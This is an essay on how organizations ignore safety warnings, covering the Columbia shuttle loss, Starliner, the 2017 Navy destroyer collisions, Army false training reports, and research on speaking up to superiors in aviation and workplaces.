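Without pictures, the engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model of how deeply debris penetrates a tile. Its test data covered pieces of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers thought the piece that hit Columbia might be as large as 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the size. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage from small debris and did not account for a tile's tougher bottom layer.

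The engineers used a similar model, based on ice, for the wing's front edge. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees, but they reasoned that it would not break through because foam is less dense than ice. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a real panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

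On January 24, so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some stood in the hallway. The team spoke for 40 minutes and stressed how uncertain its analysis was. But the title of one slide said that the test data indicated "conservatism", and only the bottom of the slide mentioned that the foam was vastly larger than the pieces used in the tests. Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support room, then summarized the findings for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham asked whether the damage was only a turnaround issue, and he said it was. The official minutes of the meeting omitted the discussion.

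Rocha came to accept this conclusion. On January 26, after talking to Boeing's analysts, he wrote that the last case they had examined showed no safety-of-flight issue. The following day a group of engineers, including Rocha, told a manager that they all agreed, although most structural engineers at the center still wanted images. So Ham could truthfully say that her experts had reported no danger. But they had reached that conclusion using a model they knew they were pushing beyond its limits, after managers had refused them the images that could have corrected their conclusion.

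### Had the causes of 1986 returned?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind Challenger. The shuttle program controlled its own schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers, and it largely paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check its work. NASA officials had told the Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the investigators found that this was not true in practice. Ham's team was required to meet every day during a flight but met five times in 16 days.

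The history of foam damage closely resembles that of O-ring damage. With each safe return, NASA considered a wider range of damage normal, and it moved both problems to less serious categories shortly before each accident. In both cases, managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, said she saw "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia.

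The Board's argument is strongest on the safety office. In 1986 the Rogers Commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters office that July but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the field centers still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the arrangement was still in place when Columbia made its last flight.

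The two cases also differed in ways that matter for choosing a remedy. Before Challenger, booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the Board found no similar record of alarm about foam. NASA had expected to replace some tiles from the start, which made it easier to treat foam damage as maintenance. Thiokol's engineers had also recommended against launching, whereas Columbia's engineers had two weeks and never told managers that the shuttle was unsafe, but asked for images to find out whether it was.

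The comparison between the two disasters has a weakness, because the Board was looking for a common pattern. NASA had stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faults it classified as serious, such as damaged wiring. Its managers could therefore act on warnings, but whether they did depended heavily on how they had already classified the problem. Diane Vaughan was also one of the Board's expert advisers, so it is unsurprising that the Board found the normalization of deviance again. But NASA's own documents record the changes in how it classified foam, and those changes support her account.

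### An authority outside the program

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, an engineering office that would set the shuttle's technical standards and alone could grant waivers from them. The office would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. With such an office in place, managers could not have quietly downgraded the October 2002 foam loss.

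The Board's models included the Navy's submarine safety program and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force launches. The Board reported that 2.9% of launches with Aerospace's involvement failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. Aerospace's checks may explain some of that difference, but the two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named experts called warrant holders. In 2006, under a new administrator, NASA moved much of it to the engineering organizations at its field centers. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with funding independent of the programs they oversee. Program managers still make the day-to-day decisions, but the relevant authority must agree before they waive a technical requirement or accept a significant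 safety risk. This is less centralized than the Board's plan, and the people who hold the authority are employed at centers that depend on large programs for much of their work.

NASA also wrote a formal dissent procedure into its rules for managing programs. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a review by higher management. In a review, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present them to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

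This would have given Rocha a legitimate way past Shack, and Ham's superiors would have had to read the engineers' reasons for wanting images. But Rocha would still have had to dissent in front of colleagues who thought the matter was closed. He had turned down Conte's offer of another route because he expected to lose, and a right of appeal would not have removed that expectation.

### Did the changes last?

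When shuttle flights resumed in 2005, NASA began inspecting the heat shield in orbit on every mission, so engineers no longer had to justify a special request for images. This change may have done more to prevent a repeat of Columbia than any right to object.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and O'Connor, still its safety chief, recommended against a launch because of other foam on the tank. Their objections went on the record and reached the administrator, Michael Griffin, who overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. In 2009 managers repeatedly postponed another launch while engineers argued about a valve that had broken on the previous flight.

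The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of this was about 68% ((111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68), so the safe flights are only weak evidence that the reforms worked.

NASA faced a harder test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. Michigan Public (2026) reported that several thrusters failed as the capsule approached, making it harder to steer and dock. NASA studied the flight data, ran tests on the ground and brought the capsule back without its crew that September. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

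NASA's decision to bring Starliner back without its crew is the best sign of progress. Managers spent months gathering evidence and did not require anyone to prove that Starliner would kill its crew. When the administrator, Bill Nelson, announced the decision, he cited the two lost shuttles. Starliner's safe landing does not show that the caution was mistaken, just as earlier shuttle landings had not shown that foam was harmless. The choice was easier than in 2003 because the crew could wait on the station and another company could bring them home.

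The decision to launch them looks worse. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's uncrewed flight in 2022, and NASA's technical authorities and dissent procedure were already in place. An independent team that NASA set up in February 2025 found hardware failures, gaps in how the spacecraft was qualified for flight, and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) says the investigation faulted NASA's own leadership and culture as well as the hardware. NASA acknowledged that Boeing had built the capsule but that NASA had accepted it and put two astronauts aboard, in a statement quoted in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

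In February 2026, NASA released its report on Starliner's crewed test flight and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class, which also includes Challenger and Columbia. Costly damage can put an accident in that class even if nobody is hurt, so the label alone doesn't show how close Starliner came to disaster. The delays are more troubling. NASA took about five months after the capsule landed to set up the investigation. The team finished its report in November 2025 (Space & Defense, *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*), and NASA took another three months to publish it. Jared Isaacman, the administrator who released it, took office only that December, so a wish to blame his predecessors can't explain the findings, although it may have been easier for him to publish them.

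## USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain: ships sent to sea with lapsed certifications

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships nine weeks apart, and 17 sailors died. The Navy's leaders had much plainer evidence of danger than NASA's managers, who could say before each shuttle loss that nobody had shown them a clear danger. The Navy's own records showed that crews in Japan had missed required training, and auditors and senior officers had complained for years that the Navy was asking too much of too few people. The Navy sent the ships out anyway, acknowledging the missing training in its paperwork.

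### Two different accidents

The Fitzgerald was crossing a busy shipping lane off Japan shortly after 1 a.m. on June 17, in calm seas and clear weather. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the sailors on watch failed to tell apart two merchant ships that were close together. The officer in charge of the bridge expected to pass 1,500 yards ahead of a ship that had the right of way. A junior officer then saw a container ship, the ACX Crystal, closer than expected and recommended slowing down. The officer in charge ordered a right turn, then changed her mind and ordered more speed and a hard left turn. The Crystal hit the destroyer's right side at 1:30 a.m., killing seven sailors. The team in the combat information center, which tracks nearby ships by radar, had not known the Crystal was there. Nobody had called the captain to the bridge,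 although his standing orders required it.

The McCain was entering the Singapore Strait before dawn on August 21. Its second-in-command and its navigator had recommended that the larger team the Navy uses in confined waters start at 5 a.m. The captain chose 6 a.m. so that the crew could rest, and stayed on the bridge. When he saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. The crew accidentally moved the steering to the second sailor's console as well, and the helmsman reported that the steering had failed, though it was still working. The crew then slowed one propeller shaft but not the other, which sharpened the ship's turn to the left, across the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The tanker struck the McCain 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report, according to gCaptain, and ten sailors died.

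Three of the sailors on the McCain's bridge were on loan from another ship, the USS Antietam, and had not trained on the differences between the two ships' equipment. Two of the three had qualification dates that matched the day they came aboard. *Disaster in the Pacific*, a series by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, blamed the Navy's touch-screen steering system for setting the crew up to fail. The Navy's reviewers found that the bridge had no posted instructions for transferring control.

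The Fitzgerald's crew misjudged the traffic around them, while the McCain's crew lost track of who was steering. Fatigue contributed to both collisions.

### What a certification was supposed to show

The Navy certifies each crew separately in each mission area, such as navigation, seamanship or air warfare. Trainers check the ship's equipment, review the basics with the crew, run practice sessions and then grade a set of exercises. To pass in seamanship, for example, a crew must rescue someone who has fallen overboard and moor the ship to a buoy. In navigation, it must anchor at a precise spot. Ships based in Japan renewed their certifications on a 24-month cycle.

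If a certification expired and the crew had no chance to renew it, the captain wrote a risk assessment mitigation plan, which in practice worked as a waiver. The plan was supposed to describe the danger of sailing without the certification, list precautions such as extra supervision, and set out how the crew would catch up. Headquarters would then decide whether to use the ship.

The Navy expected these plans to be rare. By 2017 nearly every ship in Japan had at least one expired certification and a plan for it. Almost all the plans listed a shortage of training time as the cause and proposed to reschedule the training. Rescheduling did not make the ship safer in the meantime, and headquarters rarely asked for more. If an AI program required safety tests before deployment but always let managers promise to run them later, deploying without the tests could become routine in the same way.

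### Why crews in Japan had no time to train

Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, testified to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. His testimony compares how the Navy planned to divide the time of its cruisers and destroyers:

| Where the ships were based | Maintenance | Training | Deployment | Sustainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
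| United States | 18% | 26% | 19% | 36% |
| Japan | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Sustainment is the period when a trained ship stays ready in case the Navy needs it. The Navy treated ships in Japan as permanently deployed, so their crews had to practice while carrying out missions or in the gaps between them. Navy staff called this "train on the margins".

The margins then shrank as the fleet fell from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017 while the Navy kept about 100 deployed. In the western Pacific, demand for missile defense and exercises rose sharply after 2015. Cruisers and destroyers there averaged 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Repairs also ran over schedule, partly because the ships were old. The Navy planned to keep destroyers in Japan for seven to ten years, but the McCain had been there for more than 20, according to a congressman at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services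 Committee's *Navy Readiness* (2018). The Navy cancelled 84 training events for Japan-based ships because of operations.

The Seventh Fleet, which runs naval operations in the western Pacific, was responsible both for getting the ships ready and for using them. NASA's shuttle program had a similar conflict. The fleet held no scheduling conferences after November 2016, and its staff had no working method for ranking the requests they received. No independent office checked whether the Navy followed its certification standards.

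Outsiders can see what training the crews missed, but they cannot fully judge whether the missions that displaced it justified the loss, because some details of those missions are in a classified appendix to the Navy's review.

By June 2017, 37% of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired, compared with 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired ones had lapsed at least five months earlier. By the Navy's own figures, the share of completed certifications in Japan fell from 93% in 2014 to 62% in 2016, so its staff could have seen the decline well before the first collision.

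The Fitzgerald's certifications had expired in all ten warfare areas and the McCain's in six of ten, according to GAO documents obtained by CNN and summarized in The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to these findings. Its own review found that both ships had current navigation certifications but no valid surface warfare certification. According to *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see*, a post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, the Fitzgerald had passed only 7 of 22 required tests and was not qualified for missile defense, its main job. The counts probably use different lists. If navigation was not one of the ten warfare areas, the Fitzgerald could have lapsed in all ten and still held a navigation certification.

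### Seven years of warnings

In 2010 a panel led by Phillip Balisle, a retired vice admiral, reported to the Navy that a decade of cost-cutting had directly damaged the readiness of its surface ships by shrinking crews, lengthening the standard work week and shortening the training of new officers. The Navy accepted this and made substantial changes, including ending staff cuts at its repair centers and putting about $280 million into training for engineering crews. But the number of unfilled posts at sea rose from 1,546 in March 2016 to 6,592 a year later.

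GAO recommended in 2012 that the Navy assess the risks to its new readiness strategy, including busy schedules and staff shortages. The Pentagon replied that a comprehensive assessment was "neither necessary nor desirable". In January 2013 Vice Admiral Thomas Copeman, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, told a Navy symposium that officers aboard ships were asking for more and better-trained sailors, as ProPublica's *Years of Warnings, Then Death and Disaster* recounts.

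Senior leaders also received false reassurance from a 2013 safety briefing that reported "no apparent correlation" between missed training and the accident rate. The Navy's reviewers reexamined the raw data in 2017 and found that crude methods had produced misleading trends. Similarly, a poor analysis of existing records before the Challenger accident had made a real danger look doubtful.

In May 2015, GAO warned again, this time specifically about the ships in Japan. It found that their schedules contained no dedicated training periods and asked the Navy for a schedule that crews could sustain. The Pentagon agreed, and reported that year that it had drawn one up. When GAO checked in August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials said the new schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and not yet in use. Yet in an appendix to its review that October, the Navy said it had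 developed and implemented a sustainable schedule for all overseas ships in 2014, although it said in the main text that the ships in Japan could not carry out their planned cycle.

Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who took command of the Seventh Fleet in 2015, says he complained as well. He was alarmed to find the fleet short of sailors, according to ProPublica's investigation (Faturechi, Rose and Miller, 2019). In an article published after the Navy fired him, Aucoin wrote that he had told the commander of the Pacific Fleet, then Admiral Scott Swift, how the extra missions were affecting training and maintenance. "The direction we received was to execute the mission," he wrote, as quoted by The Maritime Executive. His staff routinely recommended against taking on missions and was routinely overruled, according to his account in Defense News. The Navy declined to comment.

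Aucoin had an interest in showing that he had warned his superiors. The Navy's review also partly blames him, because his command sent out uncertified ships and stopped holding the conferences where it might have set priorities. But his account fits the record of rising demand, and GAO had been making much the same complaint in public.

These warnings got further than the ones at NASA. People recognized the problem as abnormal and reported it in writing to officials who could act. Those officials often agreed but then did too little. The Pentagon had generally agreed with all 14 recommendations in the earlier GAO work that Pendleton's testimony drew on, but had carried out only one. Agreeing was easy, but giving crews time to train would have meant telling a regional commander that a ship was unavailable.

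### "Normalization-of-deviation"

The Navy ran two broad inquiries after the collisions. Admiral Philip Davidson, who led the command responsible for preparing US-based ships, ran the Comprehensive Review. Navy Secretary Richard Spencer appointed outside experts to carry out the Strategic Readiness Review of the longer-term causes.

The second group used the phrase "normalization-of-deviation", which is essentially Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance. In the fleet, leaders made exceptions to meet urgent needs, the ships completed their missions, and people gradually forgot what a properly prepared ship looked like. The Comprehensive Review describes the same process, in which good results at sea "reinforced the rightness of trusting past decisions".

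NASA's engineers changed what counted as acceptable damage, first to the O-rings and then from foam. The Navy, by contrast, never lowered its certification standard but routinely made exceptions to it, so anyone who read only the rules would have thought that the Navy still insisted on trained crews.

In theory, captains could have refused to sail. But the Comprehensive Review found that crews, particularly in Japan, believed that even their captain could not say no, whatever the consequences for the ship. The reviewers traced this belief to the Navy's "can do" culture. They warned that "can-do should never mean must-do", but they admired the culture and wanted to preserve it.

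### Did the lapses cause the collisions?

A skeptic can argue that the expired certifications had little to do with either collision. A crew does not need a current air warfare certification to avoid a container ship, and both crews held the navigation certification, which seems the most relevant. Nearly every ship based in Japan had a lapse of some kind, and most of them did not have a collision. The USS Lake Champlain collided with a South Korean fishing boat in May 2017 even though it was based in San Diego and belonged to the part of the fleet with scheduled training time.

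The navigation certification was a poor test, however. Its exercises did not cover tracking other ships or handling emergencies on the bridge, the skills that the Fitzgerald's and McCain's crews lacked. Assessors relied heavily on checklists. When they examined the Fitzgerald in February 2017, they noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations in most of the exercises, but they left the pattern out of their summary and passed the crew.

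The surface warfare certification that both ships lacked mattered because its harder exercises could succeed only if the bridge and the combat information center worked together. The Fitzgerald's two teams failed to do this. The four ships that had serious accidents in 2017 had surface warfare certifications that had expired 9 to 17 months earlier. The lapse is less clearly linked to the McCain's accident. Its crew misunderstood a steering console, and the Navy's shore simulators could not reproduce that kind of failure, so renewing every certification might not have prepared them for it.

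The pattern of accidents also suggests that something was wrong in Japan. In 2017, only 13 of the Navy's 277 ships were based in Yokosuka, but they had three of the Navy's four serious accidents through August. Those ships spent more time at sea, often in crowded waters. But even if each had been four times as likely to have an accident as a Navy ship based elsewhere, the chance that they would have at least three of the four was under 2%. These figures can't separate the effect of missed training from the effects of tired crews or old equipment, since all three problems got worse as the Navy used the ships more.

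The skeptic is therefore right that the lapses did not directly cause the collisions, and no one could have predicted from a list of expired certifications which ship would be next. But the lapses meant that crews had missed practice, and their fivefold rise in two years showed that the Navy was using its ships in Japan faster than it could prepare them.

### Firings and reforms

The Navy fired Aucoin on August 23, two days after the McCain collision. By a hearing on September 19, it had removed two commanding officers, issued 20 reprimands, and begun removing the officers in charge of the squadron and the strike group, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2020). The McCain's captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the Navy dropped its criminal charges against the Fitzgerald's captain. Firing Aucoin may have been fair, given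 what his command had done, but an admiral who said he had objected still lost his job over the result.

The most useful reforms made it harder for ships to sail with a mitigation plan in place of a current certification. The Comprehensive Review recommended cancelling all existing mitigation plans until inspectors had assessed the ships. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Surface Forces Assessing If Ships Ready for Sea* (2017) announced that the head of the surface forces had ordered these assessments for every surface warship, starting with those in Japan. In 2018 the Navy set up a council to oversee the reforms and a new command responsible for the readiness of ships in Japan. The new command separated responsibility for readiness from the Seventh Fleet's job of assigning missions. The Navy also began checking the skills of the officers who take charge of the bridge.

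It is less clear whether captains felt freer to refuse. Davidson made remarks to officers in San Diego that some took as a threat to replace captains who would not sail. His spokesman told ProPublica that Davidson meant only that the Navy would replace an unfit ship with another, and that nobody would lose their job for responsibly raising safety concerns. The officers who heard a threat evidently had little trust in such assurances.

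Senior commanders did begin to refuse deployments. USNI News (2019) reported that in February 2019 Admiral John Aquilino, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, told lawmakers he had cancelled two deployments because the units lacked the right training. According to Navy Times (2019), he also said the Navy now planned deployments around the number of ships that were ready. One of the cancelled deployments was for an international exercise, which is much easier to skip than a mission during a crisis. Aquilino conceded that the cancelled deployments could return if circumstances changed.

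Outsiders had trouble checking the Navy's progress. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Angus King pressed Davidson for evidence that the Navy was acting on the earlier warnings. ProPublica reported that the Navy had not published its list of reforms.

GAO's *Navy and Marine Corps* (December 2018) reported that the Navy had made significant progress in training crews to standard before they deployed. But staffing problems persisted, and the Navy had finished only 30% of ship maintenance on time since fiscal year 2012. Late repairs were one reason crews had missed training before the collisions, so one of the main pressures on crews remained after the Navy tightened its rules.

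## What research shows about speaking up to superiors

The shuttle and ship cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often people stay silent when nothing goes wrong, or how often a warning works. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing employees, surveying aircrew, testing pilots on imaginary emergencies and reading transcripts of cockpit recordings. Much of the best evidence comes from civilian airlines. The most relevant military study is about the US Army, whose officers were as short of training time as the Navy's crews in Japan.

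### Reports that nobody believed

The Navy at least recorded that its crews had missed training, whereas Army officers often certified training that had never happened. Wong and Gerras, who had retired from the Army and worked at the Army War College, reported the false certifications in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) after discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders.

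A 2002 War College study found that Army company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. Ten years later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and paperwork. But a commander who honestly reported 85% completion would look worse than all the others, who falsely reported 100%.

Many officers at first denied ever filing a false report. After about 20 minutes, they usually began to hint otherwise, and then the admissions came more easily. One captain said that a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once under each man's name. Another had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would break down if anyone told him to move them. In combat zones, some units did not report contact with the enemy because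 each report required a set of PowerPoint slides. One officer falsified a report on a possible brain injury to keep his superiors from evacuating a lieutenant he thought the platoon needed.

The people who received the reports often knew they were unreliable. A Pentagon staff officer said "nobody believes the data", and another admitted having sent in the same kind of report. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". It can do more harm than silence, because a commander with no report at least knows information is missing. If an AI program required more safety checks than its researchers had time to run, its leaders might receive a full set of passing results and learn little from them.

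The study shows that officers of many ranks knew the practice well, but it gives no percentages, so it can't show how common the practice was. The admissions are fairly credible because they embarrassed the people who made them. A War College study had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970. Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army cut its requirements and sometimes accept an honest report of 85% compliance.

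### Hinting to the captain

An airliner's cockpit is a good place to study how rank affects speech, because the captain and the first officer, the second-in-command, sit side by side and can both see most of the same instruments. Researchers call the difference in status between the two pilots the authority gradient. In one crash described by the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain had almost 14,000 flight hours and colleagues called him a "guru", while the first officer had about 2,100 hours and very little experience of icy conditions. She did not speak up, and accident investigators blamed the steep gradient.

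The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), the agency counted 302 crew errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights.

First officers had particular trouble challenging a captain's failure to act. Of 28 bad tactical decisions that nobody challenged, 20 were omissions, such as continuing a poor approach instead of climbing away to try again. The NTSB suggested that first officers have no clear moment to object to an omission, so they are tempted to wait a few more seconds in case the captain corrects it. An AI researcher may have the same difficulty when managers never schedule a test.

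In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight scenarios in which a colleague made a mistake, and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one, the colleague was flying toward a thunderstorm. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right". First officers mostly hinted, with remarks such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean".

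Captains and first officers were both more direct when the risk was higher, but captains remained the more direct of the two. Commands rose from 47% of captains' requests in low-risk situations to 63% in high-risk ones. First officers' statements about what the crew needed to do rose from 4% to 16%, but they still relied mainly on hints. In a comparison with 31 female pilots, rank mattered more than gender. Among 376 European pilots, the gap between ranks was smaller than in the United States, and some European first officers switched to commands when the risk was high.

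These pilots were writing about imaginary flights, with no time pressure. In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues (2022) put student pilots under slightly more realistic pressure. The students, who were near the end of their training, decided whether to land or abort in situations of varying risk, first alone and then with a captain. The study used 17 students and 50 landing scenarios, according to a summary by Psych Safety. The captain was a real Airbus A380 pilot in uniform, who told each student an invented story about landing successfully in bad conditions.

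Students with this captain were 19% more likely to land in moderately risky situations and 15% more likely in highly risky ones, according to *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. In the moderately risky cases, they took more risk even before learning the captain's choice, perhaps to impress him. In the highly risky cases, they changed their decision only after learning that he wanted to land. Those who saw him as more authoritative were more likely to follow him. The sample was tiny and there was no danger of a real crash, but the captain influenced the students without giving them an order or rejecting a warning.

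Rank does not explain every failure to speak up. A 2010 study cited by the Flight Safety Foundation found that captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors by the pilot who was monitoring the flight.

### Fear or futility

Surveys suggest that people hold back a large share of their concerns. *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 aircrew, who said they had stayed silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) stayed silent most, and captains least. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in an older survey of 249 British airline pilots, nearly 40% of the first officers said they had failed to raise a safety concern.

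To find out how people weigh fear of punishment, futility and other reasons for silence, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for business degrees. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They could give more than one reason:

| What people expected if they spoke | Number out of 40 |
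|---|---|
| Others would label them, for example as a troublemaker | 12 |
| They would damage a working relationship | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 10 |
| They would face retaliation or punishment | 9 |
| They would harm or embarrass someone else | 8 |

The numbers of people who cited punishment and futility differ by only one. Fear looks more common than futility only if it includes fear of losing reputation and goodwill. The aircrew survey supports this broader definition, since its respondents mainly cited fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, or operational pressure. But the SIOP summary of workplace research cites some evidence that apathy is more common than fear, so the ranking is not settled. The evidence best supports social fear as the leading reason, with formal punishment and futility close behind.

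A law that protects people who report concerns can forbid an agency to fire them, but it can't stop colleagues from deciding that they are difficult to work with. Milliken and colleagues argue that people labeled this way can gradually lose the information and cooperation they need to do their jobs. They may then appear to be performing poorly, even if nobody intended to punish them.

Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile also reinforce each other. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) presents a theory in which groups learn together to withhold information. The later interviews fit this idea, because 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet thought their coworkers felt unable to raise the same issue. Some had never been punished themselves but had watched a boss humiliate someone else. In a survey of 845 line managers quoted in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*,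 only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. Many of the rest may doubt that they could safely pass on a warning.

People may also keep quiet without weighing the risks at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and three further studies to identify unspoken rules that people take for granted about speaking at work. There were five:

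- The boss probably feels attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Someone who follows these rules may not feel afraid. As quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, the researchers wrote that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". The rule about solid data would have been familiar to the shuttle engineers, and it is a poor guide for anyone whose job is to spot a danger early. A manager can't dispel these beliefs just by being kind, because people bring them from earlier jobs or even from childhood. The manager would have to contradict the rules openly, for example by asking for half-formed worries. The idea still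 needs more testing, since a later paper, *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, described Detert and Edmondson's work as the only study of it.

None of these studies examined people inside a classified program. Researchers would need permission to enter one and to publish their findings, and employees might doubt a promise of confidentiality. Army officers are probably the closest group, but Wong and Gerras asked them mostly about routine paperwork. Nobody has measured whether secrecy strengthens both reasons for silence, but it plausibly could, because employees also risk their clearances, and staff in one compartment may never hear that a warning in another succeeded.

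### When the warning is spoken

Self-reports can mislead, because people may forget small remarks or excuse their own silence. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) instead uses transcripts of what crews said, coding 14,128 turns of conversation from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. In all but two accidents, at least one member of the flight crew mentioned a hazard.

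This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a single remark was enough to count, even if it came from the captain, and some remarks came seconds before impact. A crew that speaks up about one danger may also stay silent about another. Still, the transcripts show that crashes can't be explained simply by crews saying nothing.

Many warnings were too weak, came too late, or came while the crew was focused on something else. Before one cargo plane stalled, the flight engineer twice pointed out its low airspeed while the rest of the crew concentrated on spotting a strobe light before landing. On a US Air Force plane, the copilot said "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, repeating the words, but the crew did not respond in time and 24 people died.

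Noort and colleagues also coded the three conversational turns after each warning. In 33 accidents, crews repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. In 82, they responded favorably every time but still crashed or had another accident, sometimes because the fault was beyond repair. People spoke up less when listening was poor, but listening explained only about 4% of the variation between transcripts. The researchers used averages for whole transcripts, so they could not show that dismissing a concern caused the silence afterward. They also report that crews listened less to juniors than to captains, but this result is uncertain because the printed test statistic does not match the stated significance.

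Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, studied 45 transcripts from crashes and close calls. They concluded that crews who engaged with a warning built a more accurate shared picture of the danger, which may have helped them avert an accident. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how many accidents better listening would prevent. The same researchers' review, *Safety listening in organizations* (2025), found 36 terms or definitions for this kind of listening. Most studies measure it by asking people about it, as the researchers point out in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), so research on listening lags well behind research on speaking.

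There is some evidence about which phrasings are likely to persuade a superior. Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots to rate how well different phrasings would get them to do what the speaker wanted. Captains and first officers both preferred to commands a statement of what the crew needed to do, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", and they rated requests higher when they came with a reason. Captains also rated hints from first officers fairly well, which suggests that a hint can work if the captain is paying attention. But Fischer and Orasanu had defined an effective phrase as one that also kept relations pleasant, which favored polite answers, and nobody tested whether a captain would actually turn the plane.

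For a safety researcher, the equivalent would be to name the decision that should change and explain why, instead of sending a manager a worrying graph. Leaders can help by asking for concerns first. Noort and colleagues cite simulator studies in which people spoke up more, or sooner, when leaders encouraged them or used inclusive language.

### Training crews to challenge and listen

Airlines began to treat these failures as a training problem after several disasters in the 1970s. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain started his takeoff while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, and the captain said it was. The collision killed 583 people. The next year, a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem.

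Crew resource management, which began spreading in the early 1980s, teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them. Captains practice sharing their plans, dividing up the work and inviting corrections. Junior pilots practice checking the captain's actions and raising a concern more firmly if the first attempt fails. One common script has the junior pilot get the captain's attention, state the concern, describe the problem, propose a solution and ask for agreement. Crews often rehearse in a simulator, where they can interrupt a captain without real danger. Many courses include flight attendants and dispatchers, who may notice things the pilots can't.

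The training seems to change behavior. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and often worked together better afterwards. A 2008 analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior. Neither review could establish how much the training reduced accidents.

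A trial to settle whether training crews reduces serious accidents would have to be very large. If one flight in a million has a serious accident and training halves that rate, researchers would need about 47 million flights with trained crews and another 47 million without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Conversation gives a figure of 38.9 million flights a year worldwide, so the trial would require more than two years of all the world's flights.

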